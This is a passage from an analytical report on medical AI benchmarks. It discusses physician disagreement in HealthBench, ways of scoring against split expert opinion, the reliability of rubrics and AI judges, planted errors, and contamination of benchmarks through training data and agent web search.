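Physicians were about equally lenient overall, so replacing the harsh ones would change little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate changed by 0.06 points. The criterion had more influence than the physician did on whether a reply passed, but it explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

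It is easy to misread the 81.8% as the share of the grading that comes down to disagreement. The model has no term for the case itself. If one reply is excellent and another is dreadful, and every physician sees this, the difference still ends up in the leftover part. The study's other figures allow a rough correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the chance that two raters disagree:

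$$\text{variance within cases} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.22 = 0.11$$

The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for about 60% of it. The other 40% or so reflects differences that both physicians saw between cases. The criterion explains about 16 points of that 40. The remaining 23 or so, more than a quarter of the variance the criterion doesn't explain, reflect differences in quality on which the physicians agreed.

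### Missing context and medical uncertainty

HealthBench also has labels that a separate group of physicians agreed on, which record why a question is uncertain. Reducible uncertainty means that the question is ambiguous or lacks context. Irreducible uncertainty means that medicine has no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases with these labels:

| Type of question | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
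|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | reference |
| Irreducible uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Any reducible uncertainty | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Missing context more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. The interval for medical uncertainty is compatible with a disagreement rate of about 11% to 16%, well below the 28% for questions that lacked context.

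Benchmark builders can add missing context to questions, but this should reduce disagreement only modestly, since the labels explained 3.4% of the variation. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that a label for the whole question is too coarse, because a missing fact may matter for one criterion but not for another.

The result for medical uncertainty probably doesn't extend to judgments about treatments. The three groups together have a disagreement rate of 19.2%. Borgohain and Mariathas report the same rate for HealthBench's questions about hedging, so the comparison seems to cover only those questions. If so, the physicians were mostly judging whether a reply expressed the right amount of doubt. Two doctors who don't know whether a treatment works can easily agree that a reply should express uncertainty. But when the doctors in Fahed and colleagues' study had to choose a treatment, they disagreed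 widely about patients for whom the trials gave little guidance.

### Is the ceiling structural?

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the ceiling on agreement is "largely structural" because the factors they measured, including medical specialty, the wording of the criteria and HealthBench's own categories, explained little of the disagreement. A classifier that used numerical representations of the full text predicted disagreement no better than chance.

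But disagreement would be just as unpredictable if physicians were making random slips. The data can't rule this out, because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders and no physician graded the same case twice. Two very different situations would produce the same disagreement rate:

- Every case has a clear answer, and each physician independently misjudges 13% of cases. Two physicians then disagree on 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 22.6% of cases.
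- Physicians never slip. They are unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly divided on the other 45%. Two of them then disagree on half of that 45%, or 22.5% of cases.

In the first case, the majority view of five physicians would be right about 98% of the time, so larger panels would almost remove the ceiling. In the second, no panel could settle the contested 45%. The truth presumably lies somewhere between, but nobody knows where. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge this gap and suggest that momentary inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the leftover variance. They base this range on a study in which pathologists who saw the same atypical breast biopsies twice repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. Their highest priority for future work is to show physicians the same case again. Until someone does, the evidence supports only the claim that the disagreement is hard to predict, not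 the stronger claim that it is structural.

### What a split does to scores

Suppose 60% of experts think a treatment is worth offering, 40% think it isn't, and a benchmark takes its label from one expert chosen at random. A model that always answers "yes" has a 60% chance of matching the label, and one that always answers "no" has a 40% chance. A model that randomly answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise has a 52% chance (0.6² + 0.4²), which is worse than always answering "yes". No model can be expected to score above 60%, however much information it has about the treatment.

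For a whole benchmark of $N$ yes-or-no items, where $p_i$ is the share of experts who would answer "yes" to item $i$, the limit is

$$\text{highest expected score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(p_i,\ 1-p_i)$$

If experts are split 95 to 5 on 70 items and 60 to 40 on another 30, the limit is 84.5%. The two situations above give limits of 87% and 77.5% for HealthBench, and any mixture with the same disagreement rate falls between them. A model that matched individual physicians 77% of the time might therefore be half a point below the limit or ten points below it.

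When a benchmark uses the experts' majority view as the correct answer, disagreement limits how well individual experts can score, but a model could in principle score 100% by always predicting the majority. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats an individual expert as a biased coin. If three in five experts hold the majority view of each item, another expert from the same profession should match it about 60% of the time, and would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching it on 80 or more of 100 such items. A model that beat doctors on this test might only be better at guessing what most doctors think.

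Elangovan and colleagues checked their calculations on chest X-rays labeled by five radiologists. Three other radiologists matched the majority about 95% of the time when the five were nearly or fully unanimous, and 63% of the time when they had split three to two. At spotting medical devices on the X-rays, the radiologists led Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 by more than 22 points of F1 where the labels were unanimous, but the models scored slightly higher where the labels were most divided. An average over all the items would have obscured this difference, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately by level of agreement. Benchmark builders can do that only if they collect several labels per item, because two raters can't distinguish a 60–40 split from a 90–10 one.

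### Majority votes, adjudicators and exclusions

Most benchmark builders reduce several opinions to one label. The oldest method is a majority vote, which is reliable if there is a right answer, each rater is more likely than not to find it, and the raters' mistakes are independent. Five independent raters who are each right 60% of the time will produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the figure falls to 32%, so voting makes a shared misconception worse. Doctors share misconceptions because they learn from the same textbooks and colleagues. Before a trial showed that drugs to suppress extra heartbeats were killing patients, a vote among cardiologists would probably have favoured the drugs. Voting corrects occasional slips, but not errors that most raters make. If the dispute is over values, a vote only shows how many raters hold each view.

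In adjudication, another expert settles the dispute. This improves the answer key if the adjudicator has something the first raters lacked, such as the full paper, the missing part of the patient's history or more time. Otherwise, as Elangovan and colleagues argue, the ruling is one more opinion, and a different adjudicator might have ruled the other way. In *JHealthBench-L*, the adjudicated key matched one physician with a score of 0.858 and the other with 0.898, while the physicians matched each other with a score of 0.756. Because the "met" and "not met" labels are nearly balanced, these scores are close to simple percentages. They imply that the adjudicators sided with one physician in roughly 58% of disputes and with the other in 42%. Careful rulings could produce that split, but tossing a coin would have produced much the same numbers. Builders who want readers to trust the rulings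 should record the reason for each one.

The third option is to drop contested items. This assumes that experts disagree because the items are flawed, and that the remaining items still test the same ability. The first assumption is often true when information is missing, but then it is better to repair the item. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 real consultations for which the researchers both dropped and repaired cases. They excluded a case if any of the specialists reviewing it rejected it, and in 61% of cases they added missing details or made minor changes to the recommendations.

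When experts disagree because the evidence is weak, dropping the item makes doubtful claims even scarcer in these benchmarks. Basile and colleagues object more generally that excluding contested items raises scores while hiding the true nature of the task.

Wu and colleagues avoided some of this loss. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as starting a drug or ordering a test, on a nine-point scale of benefit against harm. The scale includes a category for "uncertain" actions. A model that recommends one of these isn't penalized for harm, but it loses points on a separate measure of restraint. An error counts as severely harmful only if all three physicians rate it so; otherwise, it is assigned a lower level of harm. This rule prevents one physician from making an error count as severe, but it also overrides two who rate it severe when the third does not. The physicians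 agreed to within two points on 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate. That figure omits the uncertain actions, where disagreement was probably greatest.

### Disagreement as information

Some researchers think it is a mistake to reduce differing opinions to one label. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked people which relation a medical sentence expressed between two terms. Everyone agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed "treats". They disagreed about a sentence saying that, when antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus. The disagreement correctly showed that the second sentence was vague. Medical experts agreed on only 30% of sentences, and they sometimes marked a relation because they knew it was true, even though the sentence didn't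 express it. Aroyo and Welty conclude that a single correct label is a myth, and that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus.

Their experiments support the first conclusion for the task they studied. The meaning of a vague sentence may well depend on how people read it, but whether antibiotics cure typhus does not. Cardiologists who doubted in 2015 that closing a hole in the heart prevented strokes were being reasonable, but they were mistaken if the later trials are right. Even Basile and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea of several truths, say that matters of fact leave relatively little room for subjectivity. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) likewise separates questions with several valid answers from factual questions on which an annotator has made an error.

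A trial can settle whether closure prevents strokes in the kind of people it enrolled, but not whether a particular patient should accept a higher risk of atrial fibrillation in return. A benchmark also needs a label before the trial's results are available.

A benchmark can preserve disagreement by scoring answers against the full distribution of expert opinion. Medical schools have long done this with the script concordance test. The examinee reads about a patient and a proposed treatment, then receives new information and rates from −2 to +2 how it affects the case for the treatment. An answer's credit is the number of expert panel members who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. In an example from *Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test*, six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, so those answers earn 1,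 0.5 and about 0.17 points. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, from early 2025, GPT-4o scored 63.6% on 750 such questions. It did no worse than students on several of the tests, but scored lower than senior residents and fully qualified doctors.

A high score on a script concordance test means agreement with the expert panel. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, whose key is the spread of 13 geriatricians' answers, states that this key isn't an external standard. The scoring can also be gamed. In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage reanalysed real results and found that an examinee who chose the midpoint every time would have beaten most of those who used the scale properly. They concluded that this scoring method "cannot be recommended". In *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance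 test scores*, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) tested such strategies on three other exams and found that random guessing, at least, put an examinee two standard deviations below the average. Gaming is harder to rule out with language models than with students, since a developer can train a model to choose the middle of the scale.

Basile and colleagues favour a different method, in which the model gives a probability for each answer and the scorer compares these with the experts' votes. One common measure is cross-entropy. For each expert, the scorer takes −ln of the probability that the model gave to that expert's answer, then averages the results. Lower scores are better. If experts split 60–40 in favour of a treatment, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% scores 0.67, and one that gives it 99% scores 1.85. A model therefore scores best when its probabilities match the split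 among the experts.

Suppose a trial then shows that the treatment works. Scored against that result, the 60% answer gets 0.51 and the 99% answer gets 0.01, so the 99% answer now scores better. It may have been lucky or overconfident, but it may also have reflected the earlier studies more accurately than the panel's opinions did, and a score based on the spread of opinion would have penalised that. Scoring against opinion suits questions about what doctors think, but for questions about what a treatment does, it is at best a stopgap until better evidence arrives.

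### Crediting an accurate account of the dispute

A benchmark can instead give full marks to a model that reports the disagreement. If the question in 2020 was whether to offer thrombectomy to an 84-year-old, a good answer would have been that the procedure clearly helped the patients in the early trials, that most of those trials excluded people over 80, and that specialists differed on whether the result applied to them. This is more useful to a doctor than a bare "yes", and it would still be an accurate account of the 2020 evidence after a later trial.

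The credit is deserved only if the experts really disagree. Two different answers from two raters don't prove this, since one rater may have made a mistake. Fahed and colleagues' method, in which many doctors from different specialties judge the same cases and some judge them twice, would give better evidence. The researchers also asked each doctor whether they would propose a trial for the patient, which helps to separate confident disagreement from uncertainty.

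The model also has to describe the dispute correctly. Experts disagree about so many treatments that a model could earn points by saying so every time. Benchmark designers can prevent this by requiring the specific reason for the disagreement, such as that the trials excluded older patients, and by including settled questions on which a model loses points for claiming that experts disagree. A model should still reach a conclusion where the evidence supports one. If four good trials favour a drug and a few specialists remain unconvinced, it is wrong to call the question open.

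Even complete evidence wouldn't settle a dispute over values, so the benchmark builder can split the question into two items. The first is how many strokes closing a patent foramen ovale prevents and how many cases of atrial fibrillation it causes, which can have an ordinary label. The second is whether a given patient should have the procedure, and responses earn credit for explaining how the choice depends on which risk the patient would rather run.

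## Scoring free-text answers with rubrics and AI judges

A grader has to read a free-text explanation and work out what it claims. A program can't score it by comparing it with a label, because two doctors could both describe the trade-off between strokes and atrial fibrillation accurately without sharing a sentence. HealthBench has 48,562 scoring criteria, and a physician who spent one minute on each would need about 20 working weeks to grade a single model. Benchmark builders therefore rely on AI judges. Some have the judge check the answer against weighted criteria, and others have it split the answer into single facts and compare those with a reference text.

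### Weighted rubrics

HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric, written by 262 physicians in 60 countries. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, describe how the scoring works:

1. Physicians write the criteria for a conversation and give each one between −10 and 10 points. Criteria with negative points describe things a reply should avoid.
2. The model under test writes the next reply.
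3. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, takes the criteria one at a time and decides whether the reply meets each of them.
4. A program adds up the points and divides by the most a reply could earn.

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points of all criteria met, positive and negative}}{\text{points of all positive criteria}}$$

Suppose a 45-year-old who has had a stroke asks about closing a hole in the heart. The rubric might give 8 points for saying that closure lowers the risk of another stroke, 5 for mentioning atrial fibrillation, 3 for asking about an atrial septal aneurysm, and −6 for promising that the patient won't have another stroke. A reply that meets the first two criteria and makes the promise scores (8 + 5 − 6) / 16, or 0.44. Without the promise it would score 0.81. A single reply can score below zero, but clipping keeps the reported score between 0 and 1.

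A badly worded criterion can produce wrong scores even with a good judge. Gumus tested the EvidenceAgentBench rubrics by sending the judge every criterion together with an empty answer, which should meet none of them. On 14 of the first 30 items, the judge applied the penalty for refusing to answer because it treated the empty answer as a refusal. Gumus reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal, which fixed the problem. The test takes little enough work to use on any benchmark with a rubric.

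### Facts, precision and recall

SciConBench has no list of criteria. Its reference is the authors' conclusions from a Cochrane review, and *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* sets out how to compare an answer with it:

1. GPT-5.1 breaks each sentence of the answer into statements that contain one piece of information each.
2. Language models rewrite the statements so that each makes sense alone, for example by restoring a missing "compared with placebo".
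3. A smaller model removes statements that are irrelevant or repeat another.
4. The AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, labels each remaining fact as supported, contradicted or not supported by the review.
5. The reference conclusion goes through the same splitting, and the judge decides whether the answer supports each of its facts.

If an answer has $n$ facts, of which the review supports $s$ and contradicts $c$, and the answer supports $k$ of the reference's $m$ facts, then

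$$\text{precision} = \frac{s}{n}\left(1 - \frac{c}{n}\right), \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{k}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If an answer states ten facts, and the review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention three, precision is 0.6 (the share supported) × 0.9 (the share not contradicted), or 0.54. If the answer also covers four of the reference's eight facts, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.52. A contradicted fact lowers precision more than an unmentioned one because it reduces both factors. If the review still supported six facts but contradicted two and didn't mention two, precision would fall to 0.48.

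The splitting seems to work well. Two doctors checked 469 facts and judged about 96% of them faithful to the original sentence. SciConBench also tested the whole process by submitting the reviews' own conclusions as answers, which scored an F1 of 0.95, so the process loses little on a perfect copy. No experts took the test, and the 0.95 doesn't show what a good independent expert would score, because an expert who read the same trials would choose different facts to mention.

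### Checks against physicians

Builders usually defend an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians:

| Benchmark | Judge | Standard | Judge's result | Physicians' own result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | Physicians' verdicts | Macro-F1 0.709 | Similar |
| Med Evidence Bench | gpt-oss-120b | Majority of three physicians, 1,296 verdicts | Macro-F1 0.930 | 0.904 |
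| SciConBench, precision | GPT-5.4 mini | Each of two doctors, 129 facts | Kappa 0.512 | 0.519 |
| SciConBench, recall | GPT-5.4 mini | Each of two doctors, 119 facts | Kappa 0.695 | 0.658 |
| Jarchow and colleagues' longevity benchmark | Language model | One human rater | Agreement 0.63 to 0.87 | Not available |

Macro-F1 and kappa are different scales. On the same 1,296 verdicts, the Med Evidence Bench judge has a macro-F1 of 0.930 and a kappa of 0.861. The scores therefore don't establish that Med Evidence Bench has the best judge or SciConBench the worst.

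A judge's measured accuracy also depends on which human labels it is compared with. SciConBench's judge gave the same precision label as an individual doctor about 70% of the time, but its accuracy was 83% against the final labels, after a third doctor had settled the disputes. Consensus labels contain fewer of the individual doctors' errors, so a competent judge usually scores higher against them. Jarchow and colleagues had only one rater, so their figures don't show whether a second expert would have agreed with the rater or the judge.

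Some grading tasks are also harder for an AI judge than others. Zhao and colleagues report that an AI judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.968 when deciding whether a model on Med Evidence Bench had done a clinical calculation correctly, but 0.848 (kappa 0.697) when deciding whether it had applied evidence correctly to the patient. The second task is closer to judging an intervention claim. The physicians averaged 0.801 on it, but Zhao and colleagues warn against concluding that the AI judge is better, because the physicians disagreed with one another most on this task.

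SciConBench's figures are probably a little optimistic because it tested three models with various prompts, temperatures and reasoning settings, then reported the best combination on the same facts used to choose it. Precision was measured on only 123 facts, after six were set aside as prompt examples. The 95% interval around 83% accuracy therefore runs from about 76% to 90%, without adjusting for the selection of the best combination. The settings made a large difference. With more reasoning, for example, GPT-5.4 mini's macro-F1 fell from 0.837 to 0.706. However, the judge was given only the abstract and plain-language summary, while the doctors could read the full review, which may have lowered its scores.

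### Is it enough to agree as well as a physician?

Zhao and colleagues decided in advance to accept their judge if it did about as well as the physicians, meaning that its macro-F1 reached their lower quartile or its confidence interval included their average. SciConBench makes a similar case. The argument is that physicians are the best standard available, so a judge that agrees with one physician as often as a second physician does can replace the second.

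The comparison can't detect errors that the judge and the physicians share. Cecil and Freedman found that a single annotator caught only about a fifth of the errors in chatbot answers. An AI judge that missed the same errors would agree closely with the annotators. The judge may also share misconceptions with the models it grades, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Their check could hardly have revealed bias towards particular models, because all 159 answers came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

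Agreement statistics can also fail to reveal that a judge is systematically too severe. Suppose two physicians each mark 60 of 100 criteria as met. They agree on 80 criteria, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. An AI judge marks only 40 criteria as met, all among the 50 that both physicians accepted, so it also agrees with each physician on 80. Its kappa with each physician is 0.62, higher than the 0.58 between the physicians, yet it gives the model 40% where both physicians would give 60%, because its disagreements with them all lower the score instead of cancelling out.

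SciConBench's judge may be harsher on some models than on others, which could change their ranking. In one example, an answer claimed that antibiotics don't meaningfully shorten symptoms in children with acute respiratory infections or rhinosinusitis. Both doctors found support for this in the review, which reported no benefit for the common cold or for a persistent runny nose with pus. The judge labelled the claim "not supported" because the review used different terms. SciConBench acknowledges that this could lower scores more for a system that paraphrases freely than for one that keeps to the review's vocabulary.

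Builders could test for this by having physicians and the judge grade answers from every model in the ranking, then comparing their average scores for each model. Zhao and colleagues' sample includes only one model, and SciConBench's labelled facts come from 13 answers, which are too few for this comparison.

### When the judge decides the ranking

Gumus had a second judge regrade the EvidenceAgentBench answers. The original judge was Gemma 4 and the second was Laguna S 2.1, both open-weight models that received the same prompt and rubrics. On 8,047 decisions about answers from the open-search condition, they agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. Most researchers would take that as proof that the choice of judge hardly matters, but the agents' scores changed a good deal:

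| Agent | Mean score, Gemma 4 | Mean score, Laguna S 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 0.895 | 0.858 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0.888 | 0.839 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.876 | 0.773 |
| Ornith 1.5 | 0.839 | 0.757 |

Gumus ranks two agents only if their scores differ by at least 0.07 and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. No pair met this rule under Gemma 4, but three did under Laguna: Muse Glimmer ranked above Qwen3.8 and Ornith 1.5, and Nemotron ranked above Ornith. When Gumus hid the Cochrane reviews from the agents, the number of ranked pairs instead fell from four under Gemma 4 to two under Laguna.

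The main cause was one criterion, a four-point penalty for citing an irrelevant source as support. Laguna applied it to 43% of 169 answers, while Gemma 4 applied it to 1%. The penalty accounted for fewer than a tenth of the decisions on those answers but 71 of the 180 disagreements. Because an item is worth only 10 to 12 points, each penalty could take a third or more off the score. When Gumus left the penalty out, neither judge ranked any pair in the open-search condition.

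Nobody yet knows which judge is right, because physicians haven't graded the answers. A third judge, Ripple, applied the penalty to 5% of them, which makes Laguna look like the outlier, but the two lenient judges could both be wrong. The disagreement is partly due to the wording of the criterion. Answers sometimes cite a paper and openly describe it as indirect evidence, and the rubric doesn't define whether such a paper is "irrelevant". The judges also had to assess relevance from the answer and a list of identifiers, without seeing the papers. Supplying the abstracts would give them at least a summary of each paper to assess.

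The evidence that the agents tend to overstate weak findings doesn't depend on one judge. With Gemma 4 as the judge, 26% of open-search answers lost a rubric point because their wording didn't match the certainty of the evidence, compared with 28% with Laguna. Reporting a benchmark's results under two judges lets readers see which conclusions hold under both.

### Points for length

A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and the extra text doesn't lower its score unless it triggers a penalty. When Zhao and colleagues asked for detail instead of brevity, the median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max. The average score gain was 0.058 per 1,000 characters, with estimates ranging from 0.042 to 0.079 depending on the model and the type of question.

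To correct for longer answers scoring higher, Zhao and colleagues subtracted points from answers above the typical length and added points to shorter ones, both at the average rate at which scores rose with length. On the standard clinical scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456. The correction may be too harsh, because some of the gain from length may not be bias. An experiment that added irrelevant sentences to answers would show how much of it is.

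Scoring by facts rewards length less. In SciConBench, longer answers tended to have higher recall but lower precision, and simply writing more didn't improve F1.

### Invented statements that no criterion mentions

A rubric lists what its writers expected a reply to get right or wrong, but a reply can also contain false statements they didn't anticipate. Farrow and colleagues measured how often such statements affect the score. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from three benchmarks and had another model insert one error, drawn from a list of 13 types, into a copy of each answer. A program and an AI judge checked that each edit was small and contained the intended error. The researchers then graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric.

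On HealthBench, the original answer and the version with an inserted error got the same score in 57.7% of pairs. The original scored higher in 31.1%, and the version with the error scored higher in 11.2%. Ties were more common on LiveMedBench (76.6%), which uses cases from online consultations, and on HealthBench Professional (89.2%), which uses questions from clinicians. HealthBench Professional averages about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 on HealthBench, so an inserted error is less likely to be covered by one of them.

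If the 11.2% on HealthBench comes from random variation in grading, about 11 percentage points of the 31.1% probably do too. The rubrics would then have detected the error in only about a fifth of pairs.

Results on HealthBench depended heavily on the type of error:

| Inserted error | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when care is urgent | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
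| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% |

Physicians who write a rubric can foresee that a reply might recommend the wrong treatment, but they can't list every wrong dose it might give or trial it might make up.

Some of the errors that changed the score least often were clinically important. Twelve reviewers, five of them doctors, looked at 117 of the altered answers and said in 80% of their reviews that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They said this in every review of a wrong dose or wrong threshold. They were evenly split on invented evidence, since a made-up citation may support correct advice. Invented evidence is serious in a benchmark of intervention claims even when the advice is correct, because it misleads readers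 about how certain the claim is.

The errors were planted, so the experiment doesn't show how often real answers contain them. The original answers may also have had errors. But the result does show that a high rubric score can prove only that the reply contained what the physicians were looking for, and the rest of the reply may be false.

As a first remedy, Farrow and colleagues added the error types to the rubric as criteria. The judge then caught 90.6% of the invented evidence, but it also flagged many real studies as invented, particularly those published after its training data ended. This is a problem for a benchmark about treatments, where the newest trial may matter most. Their second remedy was to split answers into claims and search the web for support. In 380 pairs where the rubric had given both versions the same score, this method flagged about 78% of the inserted errors, but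 it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Without someone to check those flags, it is unclear how many were false alarms rather than real errors by o3.

### True statements missing from the reference

Fact-level precision has the opposite problem, because a true statement can lower the score. In the ten-fact example above, three facts didn't appear in the review. If all three are true, leaving them out makes the answer less informative but raises precision from 0.54 to 0.73.

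This probably affects SciConBench a good deal. Of the 129 facts that doctors labelled for precision, the review supported 54, contradicted 19, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 56. If all 129 came from one answer, its precision would be 0.36, and deleting the 56 unsupported facts would raise it to 0.55. Some of the 56 may be false, but nobody checked them against any other source.

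One way round this is to count only contradictions. SciConBench reports that, depending on the system, between 44.8% and 84.0% of conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. That figure is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If an answer contains 30 facts and the judge wrongly labels 2% of sound facts as contradicted, 45% of flawless answers will appear to contain a contradiction. The average share of contradicted facts per answer would be safer to report, since the same mistakes would raise it by only two percentage points.

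## Keeping answers out of training data and search results

A rubric or an AI judge can establish that an answer is correct, but not whether the model worked it out or copied it. Copying becomes possible when an answer leaks, which can happen in three ways:

- The item was in the training data. Copies of MedQA's questions and answers circulate on exam-preparation sites, forums and code repositories, where a developer's web crawler can pick them up.
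- The source document was in the training data. The model never saw the benchmark's question, but it did see the Cochrane review that supplied the label.
- An agent finds the answer online during the test. It may open the review, or a page that prints the question with its key.

### Memorising an item or knowing the literature

Whether a model's knowledge of a review counts as a leak depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. The model may be like a student who has memorised an answer key, or like a doctor who has sensibly read a Cochrane review.

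A model trained on the 2015 review of heart closure might answer that trials found no significant difference in strokes. That answer is legitimate, though out of date, if the benchmark tests knowledge of the published evidence. But MedEvidence tests whether a model can weigh the three trials, and the model may have recalled the answer without weighing them. MedEvidence's reviews all date from April 2024 or earlier, so most current models were probably trained on them.

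Follow-up questions can help show whether a model has learned the review or memorised only the benchmark item. A model that has learned the review should be able to give the number of included trials, the width of the confidence interval and the results of later trials, whereas one that memorised only the item may produce "no difference" and get these details wrong. Good answers still don't show that the model could have reached the reviewers' conclusion from the trials. To test that, researchers need a review that isn't in the model's training data and that the model can't look up.

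### Detecting exposure during training

Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's training data, so auditors look for signs in its behaviour that it was trained on the benchmark. A common method measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each item, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. The auditor compares these probabilities with those for similar items that can't have been in the training data.

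Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out that an audit can find "no evidence" either because the benchmark is clean or because the audit is too weak. For an 80% chance of detecting contamination, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the smallest share of exposed items that an audit can detect is roughly

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

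where $m$ is the number of items tested and $e$ is the average difference between seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. If $e$ is 0.2, an audit of all 1,273 MedQA test questions would be likely to detect contamination only if the model had seen at least 35% of them. For the 284 questions in MedEvidence, the figure is 74%. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula recommended too few items in all nine combinations of model and text that passed the researchers' checks.

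Some kinds of exposure are also harder to detect than others. Shihab and colleagues gave a small model, Pythia-160M, extra training on four copies each of 200 questions from a general reading test, then compared its behaviour on those questions with its behaviour on 200 held-back questions. They subtracted the gap found in a model trained without the questions. On a standardised scale, the remaining gap was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with the words shuffled. Training on the answers alone left no detectable gap (−0.01). Training on a Cochrane review is more like training on a paraphrase or an answer than on the item itself, so audits are probably weakest at detecting leaks of source documents. Current models are much larger than Pythia-160M and may retain more.

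An auditor also needs seen and unseen items that are alike in every other way. In six of the tests, the two groups came from different sources, and a program given only the text could tell them apart almost perfectly, so a detector could be picking up differences in topic rather than memorization. Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions has the same weakness, because topics also change over time. Outsiders rarely have suitable items for a closed model, so it is hard to confirm or refute OpenEvidence's objection that its general-purpose rivals had already seen MedQA.

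### What agents find when they search

Leaks during a search are easier to observe because an agent's log records the pages it opened. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the open-weight agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical question sets. A language model checked whether each page revealed the answer, and human reviewers confirmed about 95% of the leaks it reported on MedQA. The table covers four of the sets, including MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

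| Question set | Questions | Agent opened a page with the answer | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MedMCQA, longer questions | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |

The agent answered 33 of the 34 leaked MedQA questions correctly. At its accuracy without search, it would have got about 30 of them right, so the leaks probably added about 0.2 percentage points to its score. Even if it would otherwise have missed all 33, the leaks would have added only 2.6 points. On MedMCQA, leaving out the leaked questions lowers accuracy from 87% to about 85%.

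Wang and colleagues report that leaked answers inflated scores on Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own counts, because three leaked answers among 149 questions can add at most two points. The detector may have missed some leaks, as it missed about one in six on another set, but most of the nine-point gain from searching must have come from something else, possibly useful medical information.

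A link to a benchmark's website doesn't necessarily help an agent. On MedQA, Tongyi DeepResearch answered 88% of questions correctly when its search results included sites that host benchmarks or exam questions, and 93% when they didn't. The most likely reason is that it searched for longer on hard questions and so came across more of these sites.

Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have changed its score much, but the 99% isn't evidence that it can research a medical question. Valyu, an agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as PubMed, found no MedQA answers, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. Restricting an agent's search therefore protects a benchmark only if the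 sources it can still search don't contain the answers.

### Marking, hiding and rewriting questions

A canary string is a random sequence of characters that a builder puts in every file of a benchmark and nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably seen the files. Gumus put one in every data file of EvidenceAgentBench. The method takes almost no effort, but it depends on developers' cooperation, and it fails when someone copies a question without the string. It also can't help developers filter out source documents such as Cochrane's reviews, which don't contain the string.

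A private test set stays out of training data as long as nobody publishes the items and the developers of the models under test don't keep them. The main drawback is that outsiders can't audit the labels. Ye and colleagues could find the label errors in MedCalc-Bench only because they could see the items. Builders of a private set could allow some outside checking by giving an independent auditor access under a confidentiality agreement, or by publishing items after retiring them.

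Gumus is, for now, keeping private the files on 13 questions that physicians have yet to grade. Anyone can see a hash of each file, a short code that changes if someone edits the file, so readers will later be able to confirm that the files are unchanged. A hash can't show whether a label is right, though. Keeping the files private is also only a partial remedy, because a model that has memorized the review behind a question can still answer it.

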